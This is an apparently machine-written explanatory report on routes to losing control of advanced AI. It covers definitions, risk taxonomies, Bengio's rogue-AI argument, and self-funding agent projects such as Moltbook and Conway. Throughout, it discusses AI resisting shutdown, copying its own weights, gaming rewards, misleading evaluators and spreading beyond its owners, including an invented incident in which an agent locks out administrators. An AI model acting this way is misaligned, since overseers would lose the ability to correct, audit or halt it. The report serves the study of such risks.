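# How humans could lose control of advanced AI: single actors, organisational failure and competition

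## What loss of control means and how risk analyses sort its causes

In the study of AI risk, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised some version of this concern in the early decades of computing. California's law SB 53 now requires frontier developers (companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time) to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The European Union lists it among four systemic risks in its code of practice for makers of the most advanced models. Experts disagree about how likely it is. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe views ranging from the belief that such scenarios are implausible to the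 belief that they could end in human extinction.

Concerns about loss of control are mostly about AI agents, which are programs that make plans, use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and work through many steps with little human supervision. An agent that holds a company's passwords gives much more reason for concern than a chatbot that answers a question and stops.

A threat model is an account of how a harm could come about, including who or what causes it, the steps involved, and the conditions under which it happens. For example, one could begin with a developer in a hurry deploying an undertested agent on its own servers, and the agent copying itself elsewhere. A sceptic can ask whether each of those steps could happen. "AI might escape our control" is too vague to count as a threat model because it gives no steps to examine.

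### Definitions that do not quite match

The wording about cost and impossibility comes from Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies. The report's glossary still uses an older version, in which there is "no clear path to regaining control". The two definitions differ slightly, because people who lack a clear path to regaining control might soon find an easy one.

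The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of this risk, including deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote the EU's definition next to the older international one. The two are worded similarly but differ on some simple cases. Suppose a model ignores its shutdown command for an afternoon, until an engineer pulls the plug. This fits the EU's definition, because people lost the ability to shut the model down reliably, but regaining control took only an afternoon, which is hardly "extremely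 costly", as the international definition puts it. Or suppose an economy comes to depend on AI systems that anyone could switch off, but only by causing a famine. The EU's definition barely applies, because every model still has a working off switch, whereas "extremely costly" describes the case exactly.

Theft is a third awkward case. If a gang steals a model and the model obeys them, the developer has lost control of it, but it is still under someone's control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) instead defines loss of control from the developer's point of view, as occurring once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does. Under that definition, the theft is arguably a loss of control.

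These differences matter to anyone who has to decide whether an incident needs reporting. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight, and that most existing frameworks concentrate on misbehaviour by the model itself. For AI that a developer uses inside its own company, the paper proposes a more practical test, which is whether the people in charge can still reliably constrain, audit, reverse and halt what the AI does. Auditing belongs in the test because a company that cannot reconstruct what its agents did is in trouble even if it can still shut them down.

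In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that the literature discusses loss of control at length without first establishing what control is. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. People could therefore control every AI system and still lack control in this sense, if they failed to get what they wanted. Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. This definition corrects a real weakness, since much of the writing moves from "nobody can steer the AI" to "nobody can steer the world" without explaining the step in between. But it is broad. Chin and colleagues themselves say that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a long time and needs nothing near superhuman AI. Their definition is therefore poorly suited to picking out the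 catastrophic cases, and the narrower wording of the *International AI Safety Report* works better for comparing routes to catastrophe.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to hold for humans to lose control of an AI system. The system must have the capability to undermine human control. It must have a propensity to use that capability in ways that lead to a loss of control. And people must place it in a deployment environment (how it is used, and the technical and institutional setting around it) where it has, or can get, the opportunity to do so.

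One relevant capability is a model's ability to copy its own weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, onto another server. In at least one laboratory study, a model did this with files that the researchers had presented to it as its own. One relevant propensity is a tendency to collect points by fooling whoever keeps the score, even when the system could have done the task. One relevant feature of the environment is access to cloud computing, which lets an agent start new machines, something a customer-service chatbot without that access cannot do.

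The EU Code sorts its sources of risk in nearly the same way, into capabilities, propensities, and "affordances" and other contextual factors. The third group includes much human conduct, such as how a developer releases a model, how closely people oversee it, how well the company guards against theft, and how many people use it. Managers, customers and governments decide these conditions, whereas capabilities and propensities are properties of the system itself. Bengio and colleagues observe that economic incentives and strategic pressures shape those decisions. Much of the difference between threat models is in who gives the system its opportunity, and why.

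### Misalignment, and why a system might resist correction

Misalignment is a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, users or society intend. These intentions can conflict with each other. An agent that helps a fraudster empty bank accounts is aligned with its user but with almost no one else, so it makes little sense to call a system misaligned without saying with whom.

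Bengio and colleagues describe two ways an AI system can come to pursue goals that people did not intend. In goal misspecification, the goal that people give a system is an imperfect stand-in for the one they have in mind. In one experiment, training a model on human feedback made it better at convincing evaluators that its answers were right, but the answers were not correct more often. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody in either experiment wrote a bad instruction in the ordinary sense, so the problem is hard to remove by taking more care.

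Alignment and control are separate properties. Uuk and colleagues call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. They hold that developer alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary. A misaligned system can remain under control if its safeguards are strong enough. The claim that alignment is sufficient concerns only one system and its developer, and does not settle what happens to a society that runs on many systems, each aligned with a different owner.

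A system with a harmless goal might still resist correction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so staying on serves its goal, and so does preventing anyone from reaching the switch, even though its designers never specified survival as a goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference also help with almost any objective. Researchers call such intermediate aims instrumental goals, and instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. In this literature, "power-seeking" usually means behaviour of this kind rather than political ambition.

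Uuk and colleagues state the argument for a "sufficiently goal-directed" agent, so it gives no reason to expect resistance from a system that is merely erratic. How far training produces stable goals in the required sense is an open question. Design might also prevent resistance. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes the assistance game, in which the machine's objective is to serve a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and learns about them from the person's behaviour. If the person reaches for the off switch, that is information about what they want, and a machine that blocks them does worse by its own objective. Critch and Russell add that the scheme can still fail if its designers get the game's parameters wrong. The coffee robot therefore does not prove that any actual system will resist its owners, but it does show that a machine would not need something like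 fear or malice to do so.

### Active and passive, intended and unintended

A robot that guards its switch illustrates active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves act to undermine human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate so much to AI systems that they can no longer direct or correct them. They may do so because they trust the systems or because a competitor delegates faster, and over time the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. For example, a welfare ministry might hand its casework to an AI system, let its caseworkers go, and ten years later have no one left who could say whether a given refusal was right, even though the system never deceived anybody. Bengio and colleagues set out their three conditions only for active loss of control, and the condition about harmful propensity in particular has no obvious counterpart in the ministry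 example.

Active loss of control can be intended or unintended. In the intended kind, someone designs or instructs a system to undermine control. Bengio and colleagues list possible motives: malice, the belief that humans ought to have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to AI systems, which could lead some people to remove restrictions on ethical grounds. They regard it as very uncertain how common such motives are and whether the people who hold them could direct a future system to this end. Such an instruction produces loss of control only if the system also stops obeying the person who gave it. A system that obeys its owner but defies everyone else is a dictator's tool, which is a different problem. In the unintended kind, the system undermines control because it is misaligned, without anyone asking it to. Most of the research concerns this kind.

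Risk analyses differ in whose intent they use to classify loss of control. Uuk and colleagues call it "unintentional" when no human intended the outcome, even if the AI system pursued it deliberately. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead calls it "adversarial" if an AI system intentionally works against human control, and "accidental" if it results from systemic or structural causes, such as long overdependence or a swarm of agents whose automated competition for resources drains an energy grid before anyone can intervene. A power-seeking agent that nobody wanted is thus unintentional in the first paper and adversarial in the second. The second paper distinguishes adversarial from accidental events because it is about emergency response, and an accidental event calls for something like a circuit breaker, while an adversary calls for escalating countermeasures.

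Loss of control can also be classified by how quickly it happens. Barrett and colleagues report a distinction between a "decisive" loss, which comes as a quick, overt takeover, and an "accumulative" one, which builds up from many smaller failures. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, grades loss of control by its severity and persistence. All of these schemes describe the event itself, while two older and broader ones cover the people and pressures that cause it.

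### Who is accountable: a decision tree

Critch and Russell, both at the University of California, Berkeley, assume that AI technology has caused society-wide harm and ask whose actions led to it. Their method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers put the failure to be avoided at the root and split the possibilities at each branch so that the branches cover every case. They use five yes-or-no questions to sort such harms into six types.

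*TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* classifies a harm as Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", when no unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. Its real example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse that crash. The paper also gives a fictional example in which a free tool predicts, from public information, whether a person is likely to be arrested, and employers use it to screen applicants. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal. The police use the same tool to choose whom to investigate, and each new arrest confirms the prediction. Every user has a reason that seems sensible at the time.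 In a second story, the same problem affects all of humanity, as a "production web" of automated companies trade among themselves until no human can stop them.

If a unified creator exists but did not expect the technology to have a major impact on society, the result is Type 2, "bigger than expected". The example given is a social media company that generates a large body of artificial hate speech to train its filters, and then accidentally leaks it.

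Type 3, "worse than expected", covers cases where the creators expected a major impact but not a substantial risk. In the example story, an email assistant improves by learning which of its suggested replies people send. People send more of them when the assistant has made them nervous about giving offence, so it learns to make them nervous, and over some years a large part of the population grows anxious and distrustful.

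The fourth question is whether creators who foresaw harm also intended it. If they only accepted it as a side effect of seeking profit or influence, the type is "willful indifference" (Type 4). The story for this type is about a company whose automated product testing shows that users need its tools more when they cause problems for one another. Some employees object, and outside auditors cannot make sense of the opaque system, but the company keeps growing. If the creators did intend harm, the last question is whether they were acting for a state. If they were not, the type is "criminal weaponization" (Type 5), and if they were, it is "state weaponization" (Type 6).

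Diffusion of responsibility covers cases with no identifiable creator, and so no intentions to examine, whereas the other five types depend on what the creators expected or wanted. Critch and Russell describe it as a hedge in case the other five leave something out. It also reflects their main disagreement with earlier work, which had mostly pictured a single misaligned system. They name Yoshua Bengio's 2023 argument about how rogue AIs may arise as an example, though they do not dispute the argument itself.

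The paper acknowledges that an exhaustive scheme is easy to devise, since one could sort disasters by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month. Its taxonomy is much more useful than that, but it has limits for studying loss of control because it classifies societal harm, which is a wider category. A government that kills people with perfectly obedient drones is classed under state weaponization, even though it remains in control. The tree is also unclear about people who alter what others have built. The discussion of criminal weaponization is largely about someone who repurposes a delivery drone or a therapy program, and that person did not create the technology in the usual sense. The tree's questions also treat a creator as if it had a single set of expectations. In the product-testing story, some employees saw the harm and others preferred not to look, so what "the creators"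 expected depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

### What caused it: four sources

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) for a general audience. The paper sorts catastrophic risks by cause into four groups.

Malicious use is the intentional source, in which people set out to do harm with AI, for example by engineering a pathogen, running mass surveillance and propaganda, or releasing uncontrolled AI agents. The AI race is the environmental or structural source, because competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them, even though this is in no one's best interest. Organisational risks are the accidental source. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger disaster, and their AI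 examples include a model being leaked or stolen, a company neglecting safety research, and managers suppressing staff concerns. Rogue AIs are the internal source, because the danger comes from the system itself, which pursues harmful goals autonomously and which nobody can stop or correct. This could happen in several ways, including "proxy gaming", in which a system pushes a flawed objective to extremes, and "goal drift", in which its goals change as it adapts to its surroundings.

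Unlike the tree, this scheme doesn't try to keep its categories mutually exclusive, and the rogue AI category fits a little awkwardly in it. Malice, rivalry and sloppy organisation describe people, while "rogue" describes what the AI does once people have built it and let it run. The categories can therefore overlap or lead to one another. A race can make a company careless, and a careless company can produce a rogue AI. The scheme places the deliberate release of an uncontrolled agent under malicious use, but if the release works, that agent is also a rogue AI.

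### One incident under both schemes

An invented case shows how far the two approaches differ. A company sells an agent that runs other firms' servers. A rival plans to launch a similar product in March, so managers cut safety testing from eight weeks to two. The agent's training rewarded it for keeping services online, and during those two weeks an engineer notices that it has started spare copies of itself on machines it was not authorised to use. She files a report, but the team that reads such reports is busy with the launch. In April the agent spreads through customers' networks and locks out administrators who try to stop it. Hospitals and payment systems fail in several countries, and months later copies of the agent are still running on machines that nobody can locate.

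In the decision tree, the incident has a unified creator, the company, which expected a major impact because it meant to run a sizeable share of the world's servers. The next step is to decide whether the company expected a substantial risk. The board did not, so on the board's knowledge the incident is "worse than expected". The engineer did, and if her report counts as the company's knowledge, the answer changes to "willful indifference". Either way the incident ends at one leaf, but it is hard to decide what the company knew, which is a question a court would recognise.

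The same events have three kinds of cause at once. The rival's launch date belongs to the AI race, the unread report to organisational risks, and the agent's conduct to rogue AIs. Each cause points to a different remedy: an industry-wide minimum for testing, a reporting line that someone has to answer, and a training objective that does not reward staying online at any cost.

If the company's launch instead goes well, but a stranger obtains the agent and instructs it to spread and to ignore all later orders, including his own, everything on the infected machines might look the same as in the original case. The case would now fall under criminal weaponization in the tree, provided the stranger counts as a creator. Among the four sources, malicious use would replace the race and the unread report as an explanation, while rogue AI would remain. Accountability would shift from the company's leaders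 to the stranger, although the agent's behaviour would hardly change.

### Four routes

Together, the two schemes identify four routes to losing control of AI, though neither scheme as a whole is a list of such routes. In the single-actor route, one person or small group builds, alters or releases an AI system that then escapes control. Some of these actors are malicious, but others are reckless or idealistic, and the label "malicious use" fits them badly. In the organisational route, failures of procedure, incentives or communication inside one developer lead to a loss of control that nobody intended. In the competitive route, rivalry between developers or states leads each to accept risks that none would accept alone. In the gradual handover route, firms, governments and individuals each delegate decisions to AI for reasons that make sense in their own situation, until humans as a whole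 lose influence. Hendrycks and colleagues treat ceding control to AI as part of the competitive race. It deserves separate treatment because convenience and trust can drive delegation even without competition, and because it typically ends in passive loss of control, while the other routes more often end in active loss of control.

Misalignment can play a part in any of these four routes, so it is not a separate one. A lone enthusiast may release a system whose goals he has misjudged. A developer's staff may miss the warning signs in a model they use every day, and a company racing its competitors may see such signs and release the model anyway. In a gradual handover, thousands of systems may each depart slightly from what people wanted, or control may be lost even though no single system is misaligned.

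## One person or small group who builds or releases an uncontrollable AI

The best-known argument that a single actor could cause humans to lose control of AI comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. In his 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio uses numbered hypotheses and claims to argue that once a recipe for a catastrophically dangerous AI exists and many people have access to it, it takes only one person or a few to use it.

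### Bengio's argument, premise by premise

The first hypothesis is that machines can have human-level intelligence, because the human brain is a biological machine. Bengio reports a general scientific consensus on this. He argues that anyone who rejects it must either believe that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or deny computational functionalism, the view that intelligence consists of computations that could run on different hardware. He includes consciousness in that view, but the argument does not depend on it, because a machine that can plan an epidemic is no less dangerous if it is not conscious.

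The second hypothesis is that a computer that learned as well as a human would generally surpass humans. Copies of it could run on many machines and pool what each had learned, and it could read the whole internet, which no person could do in a lifetime. Bengio concedes that evolution gave brains useful learning tricks that AI systems lack. Brains also use only about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 of the chips that developers use to train large models uses around a million, though that much power is not hard to obtain. "Generally surpass" is the vaguest phrase in the argument, since a system could be far better than people at hacking and worse at running a laboratory. In a follow-up post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio answers that an AI would not have to beat humans at everything to be a threat, because it could pay or manipulate people to do what it could not.

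Bengio concludes from these two hypotheses that someone could build an autonomous superintelligence that pursues goals. Developers already produce goal-directed systems with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Users could probably state goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give such a system a terrible goal. When Bengio wrote this in 2023, he thought language models had little or no agency, but he cited Auto-GPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop, to show how easily people could add it. AI agents are now ordinary commercial products, so this step of his argument needs much less defending than it did then.

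Bengio next claims that such a system would be "potentially rogue" unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that *could* behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. The word "could" makes the claim nearly true by definition, as he more or less acknowledges. In his example, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus to kill much of the population because nobody told it clearly enough what counts as harm.

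One objection is that harm is possible but not inevitable. Bengio replies that nobody yet knows how to align such a system well enough, and that a large difference in power can make a slight misalignment serious. He draws a comparison with corporations, which society asks to maximise profit within the law, but which sometimes break the law by polluting and pay the fine because doing so is more profitable.

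The last claim is that someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as people know the principles for building superintelligence. Bengio explains why someone might do so under the heading "Genocidal Humans". Some people want to kill on a huge scale, but they are rare and hardly ever have the means. A nuclear bomb takes enormous capital and expertise, and it destroys one city. A widely available recipe for rogue AI would supply the means, and the main protection left would be that few people want to use it. The strength of that protection depends on how many people have access and how good the defences are.

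### Malicious instructions and misalignment

In the genocidal version of the argument, a user asks an AI system to cause mass death and it complies. The system does not have to misunderstand or defy its user, so making AI systems follow their users more faithfully would only make this worse. A system that refused would help, but Bengio doubts that users could be stopped from getting around its refusals. Within months of ChatGPT's release, people had found prompts that made it produce the kinds of racist, insulting or violent speech its developers had tried to prevent.

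The climate example does need misalignment, because the user meant well. So does Bengio's example of a military AI that is told to destroy an enemy's computer networks and comes to treat the enemy population as an obstacle. Another possibility is wireheading, in which a system finds a way to get maximum reward by cheating, then prioritises keeping that reward over everything else, including any rules people gave it. Bengio adds that competition could gradually select for more autonomous systems even if nobody intends to create a rogue one.

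In the FAQ, Bengio separates the malicious case from the misaligned one by asking experts to put probabilities on four statements, all of which assume no major change in regulation:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- **B:** if A is true, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
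- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
- **D:** even if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

He then estimates the risk of catastrophe as

$$P_A \times \bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr) \times (1-P_D)$$

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. If the four probabilities were, for illustration, 50%, 20%, 30% and 60%, the middle factor would be 44% and the overall risk 8.8%. If researchers solved alignment so thoroughly that C became impossible, the risk would fall only to 4%, because the malicious user would remain. C also begins with a person giving an instruction, so both statements can describe the single-actor route, with B involving malice and C carelessness or bad luck.

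In the earlier post, Bengio worries about any hacker who gets hold of the recipe. In the FAQ, he is most concerned that someone could find a better algorithm that, with the data and computing power developers already use, produces a sudden jump in intelligence. The danger would then arise while only a handful of people have the system, before the recipe has spread. Those people would have "something like dynamite in their hands", and Bengio wants a committee, not a single person, to decide what to ask of the system in the first tests. He also says that ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to cut his estimate of the time left before superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years.

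Reports that Bengio has since chaired are more guarded. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that a single motivated person may be able to cede control to a sufficiently capable system by telling it to resist interference and ignore later requests, if safeguards are inadequate. The report finds limited evidence about how many people would want to do this and notes that hardly anyone has worked on safeguards against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes misalignment as the more common concern. Many experts had to agree on these reports, so they do not show that Bengio himself has become less worried about malicious people.

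### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse differs from loss of control in that the person doing harm with an AI system keeps command of it. For example, a defence minister who stages a coup with obedient AI systems still controls them afterwards. A practical test is whether the actor could stop the system if he changed his mind.

Bengio's definition of a potentially rogue AI covers any autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm, whoever controls it, so it does not distinguish loss of control from deliberate misuse. The genocidal user in his example might stay in control throughout. The claim that one or a few people are enough is therefore, strictly, a claim about catastrophe. It applies to loss of control only if the person also gives up control of the system or the system escapes it.

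Catastrophe and loss of control can each happen without the other. Someone who uses an AI to help release a pathogen may still be able to switch the AI off, even though nobody can recall the pathogen. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares loss of control without catastrophe to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without causing the internet to collapse.

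A malicious actor would usually prefer an obedient AI system to an uncontrollable one. People who plan a coup, extortion or theft want something for themselves, and a system that ignores their instructions might spend the money, attack the wrong people or turn on its owner. Even someone who wants to kill everyone has reason to prefer an obedient system, because an uncontrollable one may do something else.

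However, an attacker who expects to die or go to prison might want a system that carries on without him and ignores anything he later says under pressure. Otherwise, the police could seize the channel he uses to give it orders, or arrest him and make him use it. An attacker may also be unable to get an obedient system. If the best models refuse to help him, he may have to use one whose safeguards he has removed clumsily and that doesn't reliably obey him either. Or he may wrongly believe that his system is obedient. In that case, the loss of control results from misalignment, and the attacker's malice explains only why the system had a lethal task.

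A developer who wants to make money faces a similar choice. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI systems that could earn their own income, pay for their own computing and copy themselves without continuing human involvement. The developer could keep all the copies on one shared wallet, which he could empty to stop them. He could give each copy its own wallet and take a share of its surplus. Or he could make the copies fully independent and take nothing. Qu and colleagues expect the first two arrangements to appear earlier because they pay the developer, although fully independent copies would be the hardest for outsiders to interfere with. They also argue that greater independence can be profitable, since it protects an agent from suspended accounts and changes in a platform's rules. A profit-seeking developer therefore has some reason to give up part of his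 control over an agent, but less reason to give up all of it.

### The possible actors

Someone who wants mass death has the most obvious motive but, for the reasons above, a rather weak reason to want an uncontrollable system. Bengio traces such motives to anger at injustice, to hatred fed by racism, conspiracy theories or cults, and to psychosis. In March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. Such people have so far lacked a weapon that could do it. Bengio's proposed remedies include mental health care for everyone on Earth and a large reduction in inequality, which might reduce the number of such people but would hardly bring it to zero.

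Someone who believes that AI should be free, or should succeed humanity, may want to create an uncontrollable system. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called it "speciesist" for humans to insist on keeping control. People with these views can hold senior positions in the field, with ready access to the means to build such a system. But their statements are only weak evidence that they would release one, and a person who thinks that succession is inevitable has little need to hasten it.

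Someone attached to a particular AI system might want to lift its restrictions for the AI's sake. They could download an open-weight model and retrain it to stop refusing requests, or give an existing agent its own money and accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people are forming increasingly strong emotional attachments to AI systems. Bengio sees a related temptation among researchers, many of whom like the idea of building human-like machines with emotions or even consciousness, and he warns them against giving any AI a survival instinct. Attachment is common, but there is little evidence of how often it would lead to a release, and many people who love a chatbot may mainly want the company to stop changing it.

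The careless experimenter acts out of curiosity, ambition or a desire for money, and expects no harm. The evidence for this type of person is much better than for the others. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) examines whether a network of software agents, started by one human and controlled only by inherited economic settings, can "survive and grow without further human intervention". The agents buy server space on a commercial market and pay with Bitcoin. Its developers first ran the code on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so calling them reckless would be unfair. However, their stated aim was to confirm that the system and its economics work, and passing that test does not show that anyone knows how to stop the system once it is live.

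Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release fully independent agents as open-ended experiments, as others did with Bitcoin. They doubt that the law would deter every developer, because a release can be cheap and anonymous. The goal a developer sets may also matter more than his intentions. An agent told to earn money could turn to spam or phishing if that paid better than honest work, even though its creator never intended it to commit crimes.

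An insider at a frontier developer could have any of these motives and far better means of acting on them. An employee with the right permissions might copy a model's weights or change the instructions of a system in internal deployment (used for the company's own work, often before release). The evidence is thinnest here, since Bengio's remark about dynamite is an argument from access and not based on any case of an employee who did this. An insider who wants power would probably keep command of the AI and stage something like the coup described above, so an insider who causes loss of control is more likely to be a believer or a bored engineer experimenting at night. Bengio's committee would stop a lone believer but would be little use if its other members agreed with him.

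### ChaosGPT, Moltbook and Conway

In 2023, only a month after the release of GPT-4, an open-source project called ChaosGPT turned the model into an autonomous agent with instructions to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The agent looked up information about nuclear weapons and posted tweets to win people over. It could not follow a long-term plan, hack into computers or spread to other machines. Bengio called it a joke, which seems right, but a capable enough agent would be just as dangerous if someone gave it those instructions as a joke as if they meant them.

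Some AI safety researchers have cited two projects from early 2026, Moltbook and Conway, as early signs that people will deliberately release highly autonomous agents. Moltbook opened in late January as a discussion site for AI agents, with a layout like Reddit's. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), the site reported about 2.4 million posts and 14 million comments by the end of March. Agents appeared to debate their own consciousness, start a religion about crustaceans and declare humanity obsolete. Screenshots of these posts spread worldwide.

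Much of the activity on Moltbook was the work of people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) looked for human involvement by measuring how regularly each account posted. Agents on the site typically ran on OpenClaw, a framework that wakes each agent at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, and a person who prompts it breaks the rhythm. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counted as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. Security researchers also found that only about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that the site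 claimed.

Irregular posting is only indirect evidence that a person is running an account, since a faulty server can also make an agent post irregularly. Li used a 44-hour shutdown as a better test, because operators had to log their agents in again by hand afterwards. The irregular accounts came back first, as one would expect if people were running them. Regular posting does not show that an agent acts independently either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that operators write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some leave it much more latitude than others.

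Moltbook shows how careless people can be when they experiment with AI agents. Within days of its opening, thousands of people had connected agents to a network full of strangers' instructions. Its operators had left the database unsecured, so anyone who found the hole could post as any agent. Nobody lost control of Moltbook in the sense used in this report, since the posting stopped when a security breach took the site offline.

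Conway Research's *Automaton* comes closer to deliberate release. It is open-source software for an agent that sets up its own cryptocurrency wallet, receives a first instruction from its creator and then has to earn enough to pay for its computing. The agent switches to cheaper models as its balance falls and stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent another server, put money in a new wallet and start a "child" with instructions it has written. The project gives every agent three fixed laws, the first of which forbids harming people even if the agent must shut down as a result. It also gives creators the right to audit every change an agent makes to its own code. These claims describe the software's design and are not test results. Because the code is public, anyone who copies it can delete the laws before launching an agent.

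The project's founder, Sigil Wen, said in a February 2026 interview that thousands of these agents were already running. TBPN Digest's summary, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), reports that he was vague about which of them made money and how. It also reports him saying that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his credit cards. If so, Wen was paying for at least some of the agents that were meant to fund themselves. He presents the project as a safety measure, arguing that it is better to develop such agents where everyone can watch.

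In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found no fully self-sovereign agent. They say such an agent would need an expected income that at least covers its costs, and would have to start new copies faster than anyone can take them down and adapt when platforms change their rules. They cite one agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and those running costs would clear about $32 a week before any other expenses. Earlier experiments with partly independent agents mostly relied on income from issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, which a single change in a platform's policy could end.

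Models have also struggled to copy themselves. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), which calls agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents", reports that models could do many of the separate steps, such as renting cloud servers and writing programs that spread themselves, but not the whole sequence. They had particular trouble with identity checks. Such results date quickly. The self-copying tests shown in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and the survey notes that the length of task agents can finish alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

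Conway also gets around the identity checks by renting servers to agents without requiring a human account. For now, the agents remain vulnerable because whoever runs those servers can switch them off. But the service shows why deliberate release requires less of an AI system than escape does. A person who wants an agent to operate without human control can open its accounts, pass the identity checks and pay its first bills, so the agent doesn't have to do these things itself.

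## How many people could do it: access, cost and defence

Bengio's estimate includes the chance that *someone* will give a superhuman AI a catastrophic instruction. That chance depends on how many people are in a position to do so. Suppose that *N* actors have access to an AI system capable of escaping control, that each tries to set it loose with probability *p* in a given year, and that each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. Any one actor then causes a loss of control that year with probability *pq*. If the actors do not affect one another, the chance of at least one success is

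$$1-(1-pq)^N$$

because the term in brackets is the chance that one actor causes no loss of control, and all *N* of them must cause none for the world to get through the year.

The following numbers are invented. If every attempt succeeds (*q* = 1), ten actors who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year produce a risk of about 0.1% a year. A million actors who each have a 1 in a million chance produce a risk of about 63% a year, even though each is a hundred times less likely to try. If defenders stop 99 attempts out of 100 (*q* = 0.01), the risk from the million actors falls to about 1% a year. If nothing changed, the risk over 30 years would be about 26%.

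As long as *pq* is small, the formula is almost equal to

$$1-e^{-Npq}$$

so only the product *Npq* matters, and halving any of the three numbers does the same good. The product is also the number of successes to expect in an average year. It makes little difference if some actors are much more inclined to try than others, because the average of their probabilities gives nearly the same answer. But the average may change as access spreads. The first users of a new system are mostly its developer's employees, whom the company has interviewed and can watch, while a public release adds people whom nobody has screened.

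### When attempts are not independent

People copy each other, so one attempt can make others more likely. Attempts then come in clusters, with more quiet years and a few very busy ones. For the same average number of attempts, clustering lowers the chance of at least one success in a given year, but defenders may have to deal with many attempts at once. A failed attempt might also teach the next person what to avoid, or alert the police.

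Independence is a stronger assumption for *q* than for *p*. Suppose *q* is 0.01. This could mean that each attempt has its own 1% chance of success, perhaps because success takes rare luck. Or it could mean that experts are 99% sure that a certain defence works, and that it stops everybody if it does. With a million actors who each have a 1 in a million chance of trying in a given year, the yearly risk is similar in the two cases, at 1% and 0.63%. With 100 million such actors, the risk is 63% in the first case but still only 1% in the second, because if the defence works, all of the roughly 100 attempts fail. Much of the uncertainty about rogue AI is of the second kind, since nobody knows how well society's defences would hold up. The formula can therefore exaggerate the effect of adding more people.

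### Well-meaning people who misjudge the risk

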